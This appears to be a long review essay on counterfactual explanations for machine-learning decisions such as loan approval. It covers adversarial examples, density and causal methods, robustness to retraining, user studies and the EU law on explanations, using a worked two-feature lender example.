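The perfect classifier shows that the two concepts differ, but it doesn't help tell them apart in practice. Whether the lender is wrong to approve (1.2, −0.6) depends on whether people with that income and debt repay their loans, which the model can't show. It may also depend on how the applicant reached those figures. The model receives the same two numbers whether an applicant really earns more and owes less or only says so on the form, but the first applicant may be a good borrower, while the second is as risky as before.

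*Counterfactual Training* treats an altered input as adversarial if the search has not yet changed any single feature by more than a small fixed amount. This captures the idea of an imperceptible change, but it would also classify a small, genuine pay rise as adversarial.

### Why the nearest point may lie where there are no data

The distance term keeps a counterfactual close to the original input, but it doesn't keep it close to any real case of the target class. This matters a great deal in images. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features. If a linear score gives each of them a weight of 1 or −1 and brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight moves the logit by 7.84. That would reverse most decisions, though hardly anyone would see the change. In the lender's model, which has two features, moving the logit that far requires a change of 7.84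 standard deviations.

Freiesleben credits this linearity-based explanation to Goodfellow and colleagues, but gives more weight to how sparse the training data are. Training images occupy a tiny part of the set of all possible images, and images of different classes lie far apart. An input that is very close to the original but that the model assigns to another class is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data. The model has to extrapolate to such inputs and often does so badly.

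Ilyas and colleagues, whom Freiesleben also discusses, found that training images contain patterns that predict the class well but that people don't use. They argued that adversarial changes alter these patterns, so the model may not be extrapolating badly. If they are right, an adversarial counterfactual accurately reflects what the model has learned from the data, but people can't interpret it.

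Data with few features have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) trained a forest of three decision trees on points that form two interlocking crescents. The forest classified 98% of new points correctly, but it assigned a small pocket inside one class's region to the other class, even though the pocket contained no training examples of that other class. A search for the nearest counterfactual can end in such a pocket.

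They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. A point in the pocket fails this test. To apply the test to a model they can only query, they sample many points around the original input, as far out as the nearest correctly classified example of the other class. They then link neighbouring points that share a class, and sample further out if a group might still connect to a more distant real example.

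Across five combinations of data and model, 29% to 81% of cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The 81% was for a forest of 200 trees trained on reoffending data, where on average 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Laugel and colleagues then ran three search methods on cases where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Growing Spheres, which looks for the nearest point of another class, gave a justified counterfactual in 63% to 94% of those cases, depending on the dataset. Laugel and colleagues did not test the 2017 objective.

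The justification test detects pockets, but it doesn't establish that anyone like the counterfactual exists. Logistic regression always passes, because all the inputs on one side of a straight boundary connect to one another. In the lender's model, an applicant with an income fifty standard deviations above average is a justified counterfactual, provided that the model classifies at least one approved customer correctly.

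A counterfactual in a region with no data can do harm even when the model accepts it. In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2020) point out that classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, especially near the boundary. A loan applicant who makes the suggested change would get the loan but might well default.

### Adding density to the objective

A program can avoid empty regions by adding a plausibility loss to the objective. Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, write the general form as

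minimise d(x, x′) + λ · (prediction loss + plausibility loss).

The plausibility loss typically falls as the density of the target class at x′ rises. Many recent methods estimate that density with a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a bell curve to fit the data and can calculate the density at any point.

Suppose the lender's approved customers are normally distributed around (3, −1), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, and almost nobody lies between them and the refused applicants. The nearest counterfactual, (1.2, −0.6), is 1.84 units from the centre of the approved group. The density at the counterfactual is about a thousandth of its peak, so the explanation describes a kind of customer that the lender has hardly ever had.

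If higher density always lowered the objective, the search would keep moving further from the original input to gain density, even after reaching an ordinary point. Some methods therefore use a hinge, max(0, τ − log p(x′)), where p is the density and τ is the median log density of the real cases. This penalty is zero once the counterfactual is at least as typical as the median case. In the example, the counterfactual must be within 0.59 units of the centre to meet this condition. The nearest such point to the applicant is (2.51, −0.67), at a distance of 3.0 units instead of 2.

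Adding a requirement can never shorten the distance to the nearest acceptable point. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) also limits how much the distance can grow, stating that a counterfactual supported by the data is at most twice as far from the original input as the nearest one. This limit assumes a procedure that replaces every input with the nearest realistic one before classifying it, and it can fail for an ordinary classifier. If all the real cases lie at 0 or 10 on a single feature and the boundary is at 1, someone at 0 needs a change of 1 to reach the other class but a change of 10 to reach any real case in it.

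### Paths through real cases

A counterfactual in a dense region of the data may still be unattainable. Poyiadzi and colleagues give the example of low-skilled mortgage applicants who are told to double their salary, which may be hard to do without first improving their skills. Their method, FACE, replaces the straight-line distance with the length of a path through the data.

1. Connect each pair of real cases that lie within a set distance of each other, leaving out connections that would require a forbidden change, such as becoming younger.
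2. Give each connection a length equal to the distance between the two cases multiplied by a factor that grows as the density at the midpoint falls, for example −log(density).
3. Collect the real cases that the model places in the target class with enough confidence and that lie in a dense enough region.
4. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, to find the one with the shortest path from the original input.

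A direct step of 2 units through a region with a density of 0.01 has a weighted length of about 9.2. Three steps of 1 unit each, through regions with a density of 0.5, have a total weighted length of about 2.1, so FACE would choose them even though they cover a greater distance.

If the thresholds are strict, there may be no path. In their experiments, Poyiadzi and colleagues started with strict settings and relaxed them until a counterfactual appeared. The counterfactual is always a real case from the data, so a lender using this method could reveal another customer's record. The path is also weaker evidence of feasibility than it seems, because the people at each stage are different, and perhaps none of them ever moved from one stage to the next.

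### Searching in a generative model

A variational autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into a realistic input. C-CHVAE looks for the smallest change to the code, rather than to the features, that gives the decoded input another class. It doesn't need an explicit density term because the decoder already produces realistic inputs.

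*Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) introduces LAPACE, which uses an autoencoder trained so that each class has its own clusters of codes, five per class in the main experiments. LAPACE draws a straight line from the original input's code to the centre of each cluster of the target class, decodes points along the line, and runs the classifier on them to see which are valid. A person can choose the first valid point, which is relatively close to the original input, or a later one that is more typical of the target class.

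On four datasets, LAPACE produced the most plausible counterfactuals of the six methods tested, although two methods that use nearby training cases consistently stayed closer to the original input. The quality of the explanation depends on the autoencoder, which was less accurate on data with many categories. The last point on each line is also the same for everyone. It describes a typical approved customer, so an applicant can learn little from it about the smallest change that would have helped them.

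Using a generative model makes counterfactuals more realistic but no less similar to adversarial attacks. C-CHVAE and natural adversarial examples correlate almost perfectly even when the searches are restricted to realistic inputs.

### The trade in the CEL benchmark

These remedies are hard to compare because each paper uses its own data, models and measures. CEL, the benchmark by Furman and colleagues, runs 14 methods under common conditions and covers 18 datasets, 13 for classification and 5 for predicting a number. It measures plausibility as the log density under a normalizing flow.

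Its classification plots compare seven methods that explain individual decisions. CADEX (from "constrained adversarial examples") gave the closest counterfactuals but only moderate density. PPCEF, which includes a density term from a normalizing flow, and C-CHVAE came next in closeness and had high density. Giving up a little proximity can therefore make counterfactuals much more plausible. But PPCEF has an advantage in this comparison because it optimises the same kind of density estimate that the benchmark uses to score it.

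The benchmark doesn't establish how the 2017 method compares with others. Furman and colleagues conclude that the method produces close counterfactuals that may fall in regions of low density, but they leave it out of their classification plots. They also give its running time as 7.4 seconds on the regression tasks but as under one second in the conclusion.

### Training the classifier instead

Adding a density term changes the explanation but not the model. *Counterfactual Training* warns that one can generate plausible counterfactuals even for a model that is highly vulnerable to implausible ones. An applicant may be better off with the plausible explanation, but a developer who sees only that explanation won't learn that the model also approves nonsensical inputs close to the original. The nearest counterfactual, found without the density term, would have revealed this.

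*Counterfactual Training* proposes changing the classifier so that its counterfactuals become plausible. During training, the program repeatedly searches for the current model's counterfactuals and adds two main terms to the usual classification loss.

The first term compares the model's output for the target class at a finished counterfactual with its output at a real example of that class. Training lowers the output at the counterfactual and raises it at the real example, so an unrealistic counterfactual loses the score that made it valid. The two effects gradually balance as the counterfactuals come to resemble real examples.

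The second term uses unfinished counterfactuals from early in the search, which count as adversarial examples under the small-change criterion. The program trains the model to keep assigning them the original class. Generating them takes almost no extra computation because the search already passes through them.

The experiments compared this training with ordinary training on nine datasets. On seven of them, it significantly reduced the average distance between the counterfactuals and real examples of the target class, by between 6% and 59%. The largest reduction was on artificial data in the shape of two circles. On three of the four real tabular datasets the reduction was about 10%, and the fourth, the census data, showed no significant change. The search used in these experiments has its own term for agreement with what the model has learned, so the figures don't show how much a search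 that minimises distance alone would improve.

The researchers also prevented the search from changing certain features, such as age. The distance to a valid counterfactual then fell on six datasets but rose by 18% on data about credit card defaults and by 35% on handwritten digits. The increase for digits may be a good sign, because tiny adversarial changes can alter an ordinary network's prediction, which puts its counterfactuals very close to the original input. A model that resists those changes requires larger ones.

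Only whoever trains the model can use this approach. If a lender has already refused someone, retraining the classifier can't explain that refusal, because the new model has a different decision boundary.

### Why points on the boundary fail after retraining

Lenders often retrain their models when new data arrive. Suppose that retraining changes the constant in the lender's logit from −1.2 to −1.3 and leaves the weights unchanged. The logit at (1.2, −0.6) then falls from 0 to −0.1. An applicant who made every change in the explanation would be refused again, even though the explanation is still true of the old model.

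The nearest counterfactual is unusually fragile because it has no margin beyond the decision threshold. If retraining is equally likely to raise or lower the logit at that point, the advice fails half the time, however small the shifts are. Aiming for a more confident prediction makes failure less likely. The table shows how much a margin would help the lender's applicant if the shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5.

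| Target logit | Distance from the original input | Chance of approval after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 84% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 98% |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 99.9% |

The first half-unit of margin adds 34 percentage points and the last adds about 2, so a moderate margin gives most of the benefit.

The lender might also replace its model with another that is just as accurate. Statisticians call the existence of several such models predictive multiplicity. A second model might have the logit 0.8·income − 0.6·debt − 1.2, which gives income more weight than debt. It approves (1.2, −0.6) with a logit of 0.12, but refuses (0, −1.5), the nearest counterfactual under L1 distance, with a logit of −0.3. That counterfactual changes only debt, so it relies entirely on the weight that the first model happened to give to debt.

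Pawelczyk and colleagues (2020) generated counterfactuals for one model and tested how often they stayed valid on other linear models and random forests of similar accuracy, using two credit datasets. Counterfactuals from a variational autoencoder stayed valid more often than those from Growing Spheres or an integer-programming method in almost every comparison, but they required larger changes.

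The way the two methods treated records of late payments suggests why. The integer-programming method often left these records unchanged, or changed only some of them, to stay close to the original input. The autoencoder's counterfactuals had payment records much like those of people the model had correctly classified as reliable, and another model trained on the same kind of data is likely to approve such people too.

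### How often counterfactuals fail, and what robustness costs

Kostrzewa and colleagues generated counterfactuals for one model, then trained 30 new models on samples from data the first model had not used, and counted how many of the new models classified the counterfactuals as the target class. The table gives their results for a neural network and for logistic regression on the FICO credit data, also known as HELOC. Distances are L1, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1.

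| Method | Neural network: distance | Neural network: survival | Logistic regression: distance | Logistic regression: survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPCEF | 1.79 | 65% | 1.80 | 42% |
| RobX, low threshold | 1.39 | 79% | 1.30 | 43% |
| RobX, high threshold | 3.35 | 97% | 4.68 | 99.6% |
| BetaRCE | 1.86 | 79% | 2.70 | 90% |
| CROCE, γ = 0.7 | 2.20 | 93% | 3.38 | 99.9% |
| CROCE, γ = 0.8 | 2.56 | 97% | 4.41 | 100% |

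PPCEF was the only method in the comparison with no protection against model changes. More than a third of its counterfactuals failed for the neural network, and more than half for logistic regression. With a milder change, adding new cases to the original training data, the failure rate fell to about 20% for the neural network but stayed at 58% for logistic regression. The comparison doesn't include the 2017 method, but there is little reason to expect its counterfactuals to do better, because they have no margin when the target is the threshold.

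These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that counterfactuals supported by the data carry over well to changed models, since PPCEF has a density term. Its counterfactuals were closer to real cases than those of RobX or BetaRCE, yet they failed more often. This is probably because density keeps counterfactuals away from the boundary only when the classes are well separated. In the example with the cluster around (3, −1), the density requirement moves the counterfactual to a logit of 0.84, far from the boundary. On the credit data, the classes overlap so much that the neural network was only 71% accurate, and typical cases lie right next to the boundary. On the crescent-shaped data, where the network was 99.7% accurate, all of PPCEF's counterfactuals survived.

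RobX takes an existing counterfactual and moves it until the model gives sufficiently high and stable scores to the points around it. This resembles requiring a more confident prediction, but for a whole neighbourhood instead of one point. Raising RobX's threshold from the lowest workable value to the highest made nearly all the counterfactuals stay valid when the model changed, but put them 2.4 times as far from the original input for the neural network and 3.6 times as far for logistic regression.

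A high score from one model can be misleading, because a network may also be confident in regions where it has no data and where other models disagree with it. CROCE, the method that Kostrzewa and colleagues propose, looks for agreement across an ensemble. It trains 40 models on resampled versions of the training data and averages their probabilities for the target class at each real case. A normalizing flow then learns how dense the data are at each level of that average, s. The search solves

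minimise ‖x′ − x‖₁ + α · max(0, τ − log p(x′ | s)), with s between γ and 1,

where the first term is the L1 distance and γ is the lowest average the user will accept. The density term does the work of both the plausibility loss and the prediction loss.

On the neural network, CROCE with γ at 0.8 matched the survival rate of the more cautious version of RobX, and its distance was about a quarter shorter. As with the lender's margin, further increases brought less benefit. Raising γ to 0.9 added only one percentage point of survival and increased the distance from 2.56 to 3.25.

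Kostrzewa and colleagues describe γ as the minimum share of models that should agree, but the formula averages probabilities. If all 40 models gave the target class a probability of 0.7, they would agree unanimously, but the average would be only 0.7. Setting γ to 0.9 therefore requires the models to be confident as well as to agree, and both requirements move the counterfactual farther from the original input.

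The objective also doesn't include the model being explained, so nothing guarantees that the counterfactuals are valid for that model, although CROCE's nearly always were in most of the tests. Robustness can conflict with plausibility too. For logistic regression on the crescent-shaped data, CROCE's counterfactuals always stayed valid when the model changed, but they were twice as far from the original input as PPCEF's and about three times as far from real cases of the target class.

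LAPACE makes counterfactuals more robust by moving them towards the centre of the class. Jiang and colleagues retrained each classifier 20 times on different selections of the data. The share of counterfactuals that remained valid rose steadily along the line from the first valid point to the centre of the cluster, where it reached 100%.

All these tests change the sample but not the population. A lender that retrains its model after a recession, or adopts a stricter lending policy, may move the boundary much further than it varied across the 40 models in the ensemble. Kostrzewa and colleagues acknowledge that the robustness may not hold for changes outside the ensemble's range.

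## What people can learn from the nearest counterfactual and do with it

Researchers have proposed more than 350 algorithms for generating counterfactuals (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025, *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*), but far fewer experiments have tested the explanations on people. *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes the usual argument for minimising distance, which is that people prefer simpler explanations and are more inclined to act on advice that asks for smaller changes. Even if both claims are true, the nearest counterfactual may teach someone little about the model or give them poor advice.

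### A learning game

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested whether people learn more from the nearest counterfactual or from a plausible one, here meaning one from the model's training data. Participants ran a zoo with a pack of aliens and chose how many leaves of each of five plants to feed them. The pack then grew or shrank. After every second round, the game showed participants a better alternative to each of their last two choices, which was the nearest counterfactual for one group and a plausible one for the other.

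Under the hidden rule, growth rose with the amount of plant 2, but only if the player also fed the aliens one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. Players had twelve rounds to work out a good diet.

Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people online and analysed 74 of them after removing those who rushed or failed attention checks. The 40 people who saw the nearest counterfactuals ended with larger packs than the 34 who saw plausible ones, although the researchers had expected the plausible examples to help more. The differences were significant in the last two rounds.

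The evidence for this is modest. Averaged over the whole game, the difference between the groups wasn't significant. The printed test statistics for the last two rounds seem to be swapped. If so, the p-value for round 11 is 0.012, but that isn't corrected for comparing twelve rounds, and the usual correction would raise it to about 0.14. Only the difference in round 12 remains clearly significant after correction. Each round multiplied the previous pack by a factor between 0 and 2, so that difference may reflect small advantages that built up over the game. The checks also removed more people from the plausible group (16) than from the other (10).

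The group with larger packs was no better at identifying which plants mattered. Both groups classified about three of the five plants correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5, and rated the explanations equally helpful. The nearest counterfactuals apparently helped people choose better diets without making the rule clearer to them.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that plausible examples gave players little help because nobody knows what a typical alien diet looks like. These examples also differed more from the player's own choice, which may have made them harder to learn from. Loan applicants do have some idea of which incomes and debts are realistic, so the result may not apply to them. Players could also make any change, and changing one plant never affected another. The experiment had no group without explanations, although the same researchers had found in a separate study that nearest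 counterfactuals were better than no explanation.

### Advice after a refusal

Upadhyay and colleagues set a task closer to reapplying for a loan. Participants played careers advisers to students who had been turned down for an internship. Each student's CV rated four skills from 0 to 5 stars, and the refusal came with one of two explanations. The counterfactual showed the nearest CV that would have been good enough. The other, known as reason codes, listed the three most important skills in order but gave no target for any of them. US lenders already send similar lists because credit law requires them to state the main reasons for a refusal.

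The adviser then chose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters. Each course added one star to one skill. The students were short of money and at risk of eviction, so the plan had to succeed and finish early. Participants earned a larger bonus for successful plans that finished sooner.

The program that generated the counterfactuals had no information about the timetable. The courses it suggested fitted into two semesters in some tasks but took three in others, where another combination would have worked in two. After exclusions, about 100 people took part in each of three experiments, and everyone saw both kinds of explanation. The table gives the average results.

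| Experiment and explanation | Students accepted | Semesters if the suggested courses took two | Semesters if they took three | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 | 74% |
| 1: reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 | 26% |
| 2: bar chart of feature weights | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 | 76% |
| 2: reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 | 24% |
| 3: two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 | 75% |
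| 3: reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 | 25% |

In the first experiment, the exact targets in the counterfactual did not significantly raise the success rate, but they made people less flexible. Most people chose the suggested courses even when these took three semesters. In those cases, successful plans based on the counterfactual averaged 2.90 semesters, so only about one in ten used the quicker route, compared with about half of those based on reason codes.

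Offering two counterfactuals raised the success rate by 16 percentage points over reason codes. The third experiment also included tasks in which only one of the two counterfactuals could be completed in two semesters. People tended to pick that one, and their successful plans took 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 with reason codes. When neither option was quick, people rarely looked for a third. These results support giving people a diverse set of counterfactuals, as long as at least one suits them.

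The semester averages leave out plans that failed. In the third experiment, more of the plans based on reason codes failed, and some of these were probably attempts at a quick route. A student who is refused again is worse off than one who gets the internship a semester late, so the table overstates the advantage of reason codes in that experiment.

About three-quarters of participants preferred counterfactuals to reason codes, mainly because they liked having specific targets. Their preference is therefore weak evidence about which explanation helps more when the plan is affected by circumstances the program doesn't know about.

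Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that the participants weren't the people who had been refused and that both the data and the model were simple and artificial. They argue that the experiment still proves that counterfactuals can fail in this way, and that real life has more complications than a course timetable. That is fair, but they designed the timetables to conflict with the advice, so the results don't show how often such conflicts occur. The reason codes were also unusually informative because the model was a logistic regression, which ranks skills the same way for every student, whereas a feature's importance in a neural network can vary from case to case.

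The effect may also depend on the person's role. Upadhyay and colleagues contrast their findings with a study by Lee and Chew of people who used an AI system's assessments of patients. In that study, people were less likely to accept wrong assessments when shown counterfactuals than when shown feature-based explanations. Someone checking a system's answer can use a counterfactual to test it, but a refused applicant may treat one as an instruction.

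### When one change causes another

In the internship task, a course improved one skill without changing the others. Minimising distance likewise treats every feature as if it could change independently. The resulting counterfactual can have a higher income and the same debt, even if the applicant can't raise one without changing the other.

Suppose the lender's applicant at (0, 1) takes on half a unit of debt for every extra unit of income, perhaps because a better-paid job requires a car. The table shows what happens when the applicant follows three of the counterfactuals found earlier. Each should give a logit of 0.

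| Action | Resulting income | Resulting debt | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income by 3.33 | 3.33 | 2.67 | −1.33 |
| Raise income by 1.2 and pay off 1.6 of debt | 1.2 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Pay off 2.5 of debt | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

The first two actions lead to another refusal. The model would still approve an income of 3.33 with a debt of 1, but the applicant doesn't end up with those values. The third action works because, in this example, paying off debt has no effect on income.

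Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) prove in *Algorithmic Recourse* that, special cases aside, changing only the features a counterfactual lists will produce that counterfactual if and only if none of those features affects any others. A person can try to hold the affected features constant, but the distance function doesn't count the effort this takes.

Links between features can also make a change easier than the counterfactual suggests. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, someone has a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. This person is $25,000 short, so the two simplest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 and a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a rise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance. That adds another $15,000 to the total, so a salary of $85,000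 is enough.

### The cheapest intervention

Karimi and colleagues propose searching over actions instead of inputs. If a is an action and x_a is the person's features after all its consequences, the problem is to

minimise cost(a) over all feasible a, subject to f(x_a) giving the wanted decision.

Calculating x_a requires a causal model, a set of equations that give each feature in terms of its causes. For the lender's applicant, the equation is debt = 0.5·income + u, where u stands for everything else that affects debt. The calculation has three steps.

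1. Work out u from the applicant's record. Income is 0 and debt is 1, so u is 1.
2. Apply the action, such as raising income by 2.
3. Recalculate the features that depend on it. Debt becomes 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2.

Suppose the applicant raises income by r and pays off p of debt. The logit rises by 0.2r + 0.8p, because the extra debt cancels two-thirds of the benefit of extra income. If effort is √(r² + p²), the applicant can add 2 to the logit with the least effort by raising income by 0.59 and paying off 2.35 of debt. The applicant ends at about (0.59, −1.06).

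That point is 2.14 units from the original input, while the nearest counterfactual, (1.2, −0.6), is only 2 units away. But reaching the nearest counterfactual takes more effort (2.51 against 2.43), because the applicant would have to pay off 2.2 of debt to offset the debt that the higher income adds. The difference in effort is small here, and the greater benefit of the causal calculation is that it gives the applicant the right amount to pay off.

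This approach also allows for features that someone can change only indirectly, such as a credit score, which may rise when they save more. A program that treats such a feature as fixed, like race or place of birth, will miss plans that improve it.

Karimi and colleagues tried their method on German credit records, using a causal model with four features. One applicant was a 32-year-old man seeking $1,938 over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual required him to be six years older. The intervention requiring the least effort was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which also shortened the loan by two months. For 50 refused applicants, actions taken from counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than the least-effort interventions with a logistic regression classifier, and 65% more with a decision tree.

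Nobody carried out these plans. The figures compare the effort each plan requires within a causal model whose equations the researchers fitted to the data, so they show how much effort the method would save if that model were correct. Karimi and colleagues accept that the true causal model is rarely known and call this their main limitation. If the model is wrong, an applicant who follows the plan can still be refused. For example, if each extra unit of income actually adds 0.8 to the applicant's debt instead of 0.5, the plan that seemed to require the least effort leaves the logit at −0.14.

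### Penalties for breaking causal rules

Some methods still search over inputs but penalise causally unlikely combinations. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) trains a variational autoencoder to generate counterfactuals under two kinds of penalty. Hard constraints are rules the user writes, such as that age can't fall, or that someone who gains a higher level of education must also become older. Soft constraints come from a causal graph, which shows which features affect which others. An algorithm infers this graph from the data before training.

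Markou and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. All the counterfactuals were valid, and the share that obeyed the hard rules ranged from 75% to 95%, higher than for earlier methods in almost every comparison. These figures contradict the abstract, which describes the method as "guaranteeing feasibility". On the Adult census data, a quarter of the counterfactuals from the version trained on the age rule made the person younger. Clipping age at its original value would have prevented all these violations.

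The soft penalty is a crude substitute for a causal model. It pushes the covariance of two features towards zero if the graph doesn't connect them and above a minimum if it does. Covariance is positive when two features tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. It has no direction, so the penalty is the same whether income raises debt or debt raises income. With a positive minimum, the printed formula also penalises connected features that move in opposite directions, such as savings and debt. The counterfactuals it produces may contain more realistic combinations of values, but the penalty doesn't predict what will happen to a person who acts on one.

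### How far one can go without a causal model

Wachter and colleagues anticipated the objection about causes in 2017, replying that accurate causal models are difficult to build and interpret. In their diabetes example, an organisation would have to work out how age, body mass index and number of pregnancies affect one another, then explain this to the public. They thought such a model might help experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment to move a patient out of a risk group. For ordinary explanations, they wanted to show how much was possible with minimal assumptions.

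Their main example was checking a record for mistakes. If the lender has recorded the applicant's debt as 1 when it was −1.5, correcting the entry changes only that number, so the counterfactual correctly predicts approval whatever the relationship between income and debt. Karimi and colleagues agree that counterfactuals are useful for finding inaccurate data and testing models for bias.

The reply is much weaker when the aim is to help people get a better result next time. Leaving out the causal model then still involves a causal assumption, either that no feature affects another or that people can prevent such effects without effort or expense. Wachter and colleagues themselves suggested calculating changes in income together with changes in career so that a counterfactual would describe a realistic situation, which requires some knowledge of how the two are connected.

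### Hidden assumptions in the advice

Causal links are part of a wider problem described in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019), which identifies four assumptions that must hold for such explanations to be useful.

Acting on a counterfactual assumes that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. Suppose a lender considers income and length of employment, and tells an applicant to earn more. The applicant could find a better-paid job or wait for a raise in the current one, but either would also change length of employment. A new job resets it to zero, so the lender may refuse again. Waiting for a raise increases it, so a smaller raise may be enough.

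This mistake is easier to make when the explanation mentions few features. An applicant told only to earn more may not know that the lender also considers length of employment. The definition of a counterfactual requires all other features to stay the same, but the applicant can't keep them the same without knowing what they are.

The second assumption is that the spread of the training data can put different features on a common scale. A year of employment might count as much as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. The two lenders could then give the same applicant different advice, even though each change would be just as hard for the applicant with either lender.

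Third, the explanation treats the decision as separate from the rest of a person's life. Someone planning to change jobs for better health insurance would be unwise to stay in their current job just to improve a credit application. Conversely, a higher income has benefits beyond the loan, so it may be worth pursuing even when another change would be easier.

The fourth assumption is that the model stays stable over time, that making a helpful change larger never hurts the result, and that the model has only two outcomes. Loan decisions have more than two outcomes, because lenders also set interest rates. A counterfactual that would secure a high-interest loan is useless to someone who can afford only a low rate, and the lender may have chosen the rate that earns it the most.

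To deal with instability, Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise. If an applicant made the recommended changes, the lender would have to approve the loan even if it had since retrained its model. This rule would be hard to apply to someone who raised their income by changing jobs, because the lender could say that the applicant had also changed a feature that was supposed to stay the same.

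To suggest changes that suit someone, a lender might need to know about their health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade people's privacy to respect their choices. Offering several counterfactuals lets people choose for themselves, but it also reveals more of the model. In the lender's two-feature model, two points on the boundary are enough to draw the whole line. Upadhyay and colleagues limited their set to two counterfactuals partly for this reason.

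### What European law requires

Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which isn't legally binding. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but Wachter and colleagues thought this didn't include the reasons for a particular decision. They also pointed out that any right to an explanation would cover only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

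"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that organisations go further than the law requires and provide counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, including those that are only partly automated. This would give people information they could use without requiring companies to disclose how their algorithms work.

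The Court of Justice of the European Union has since interpreted Article 15 more generously. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that people in this position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula isn't enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

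The Court added that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a variation in their data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual does this, but the Court did not ask for the nearest one or prescribe a distance function, so a lender has some freedom to choose which variation to describe. The Court was also referring to how the past result would have differed, and did not address whether the person could make the change without affecting anything else.

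Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a human decision-maker relies on an AI system's output. It applies to most systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including many used for credit scoring. People can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives them that right. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. However, it depends on the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses.
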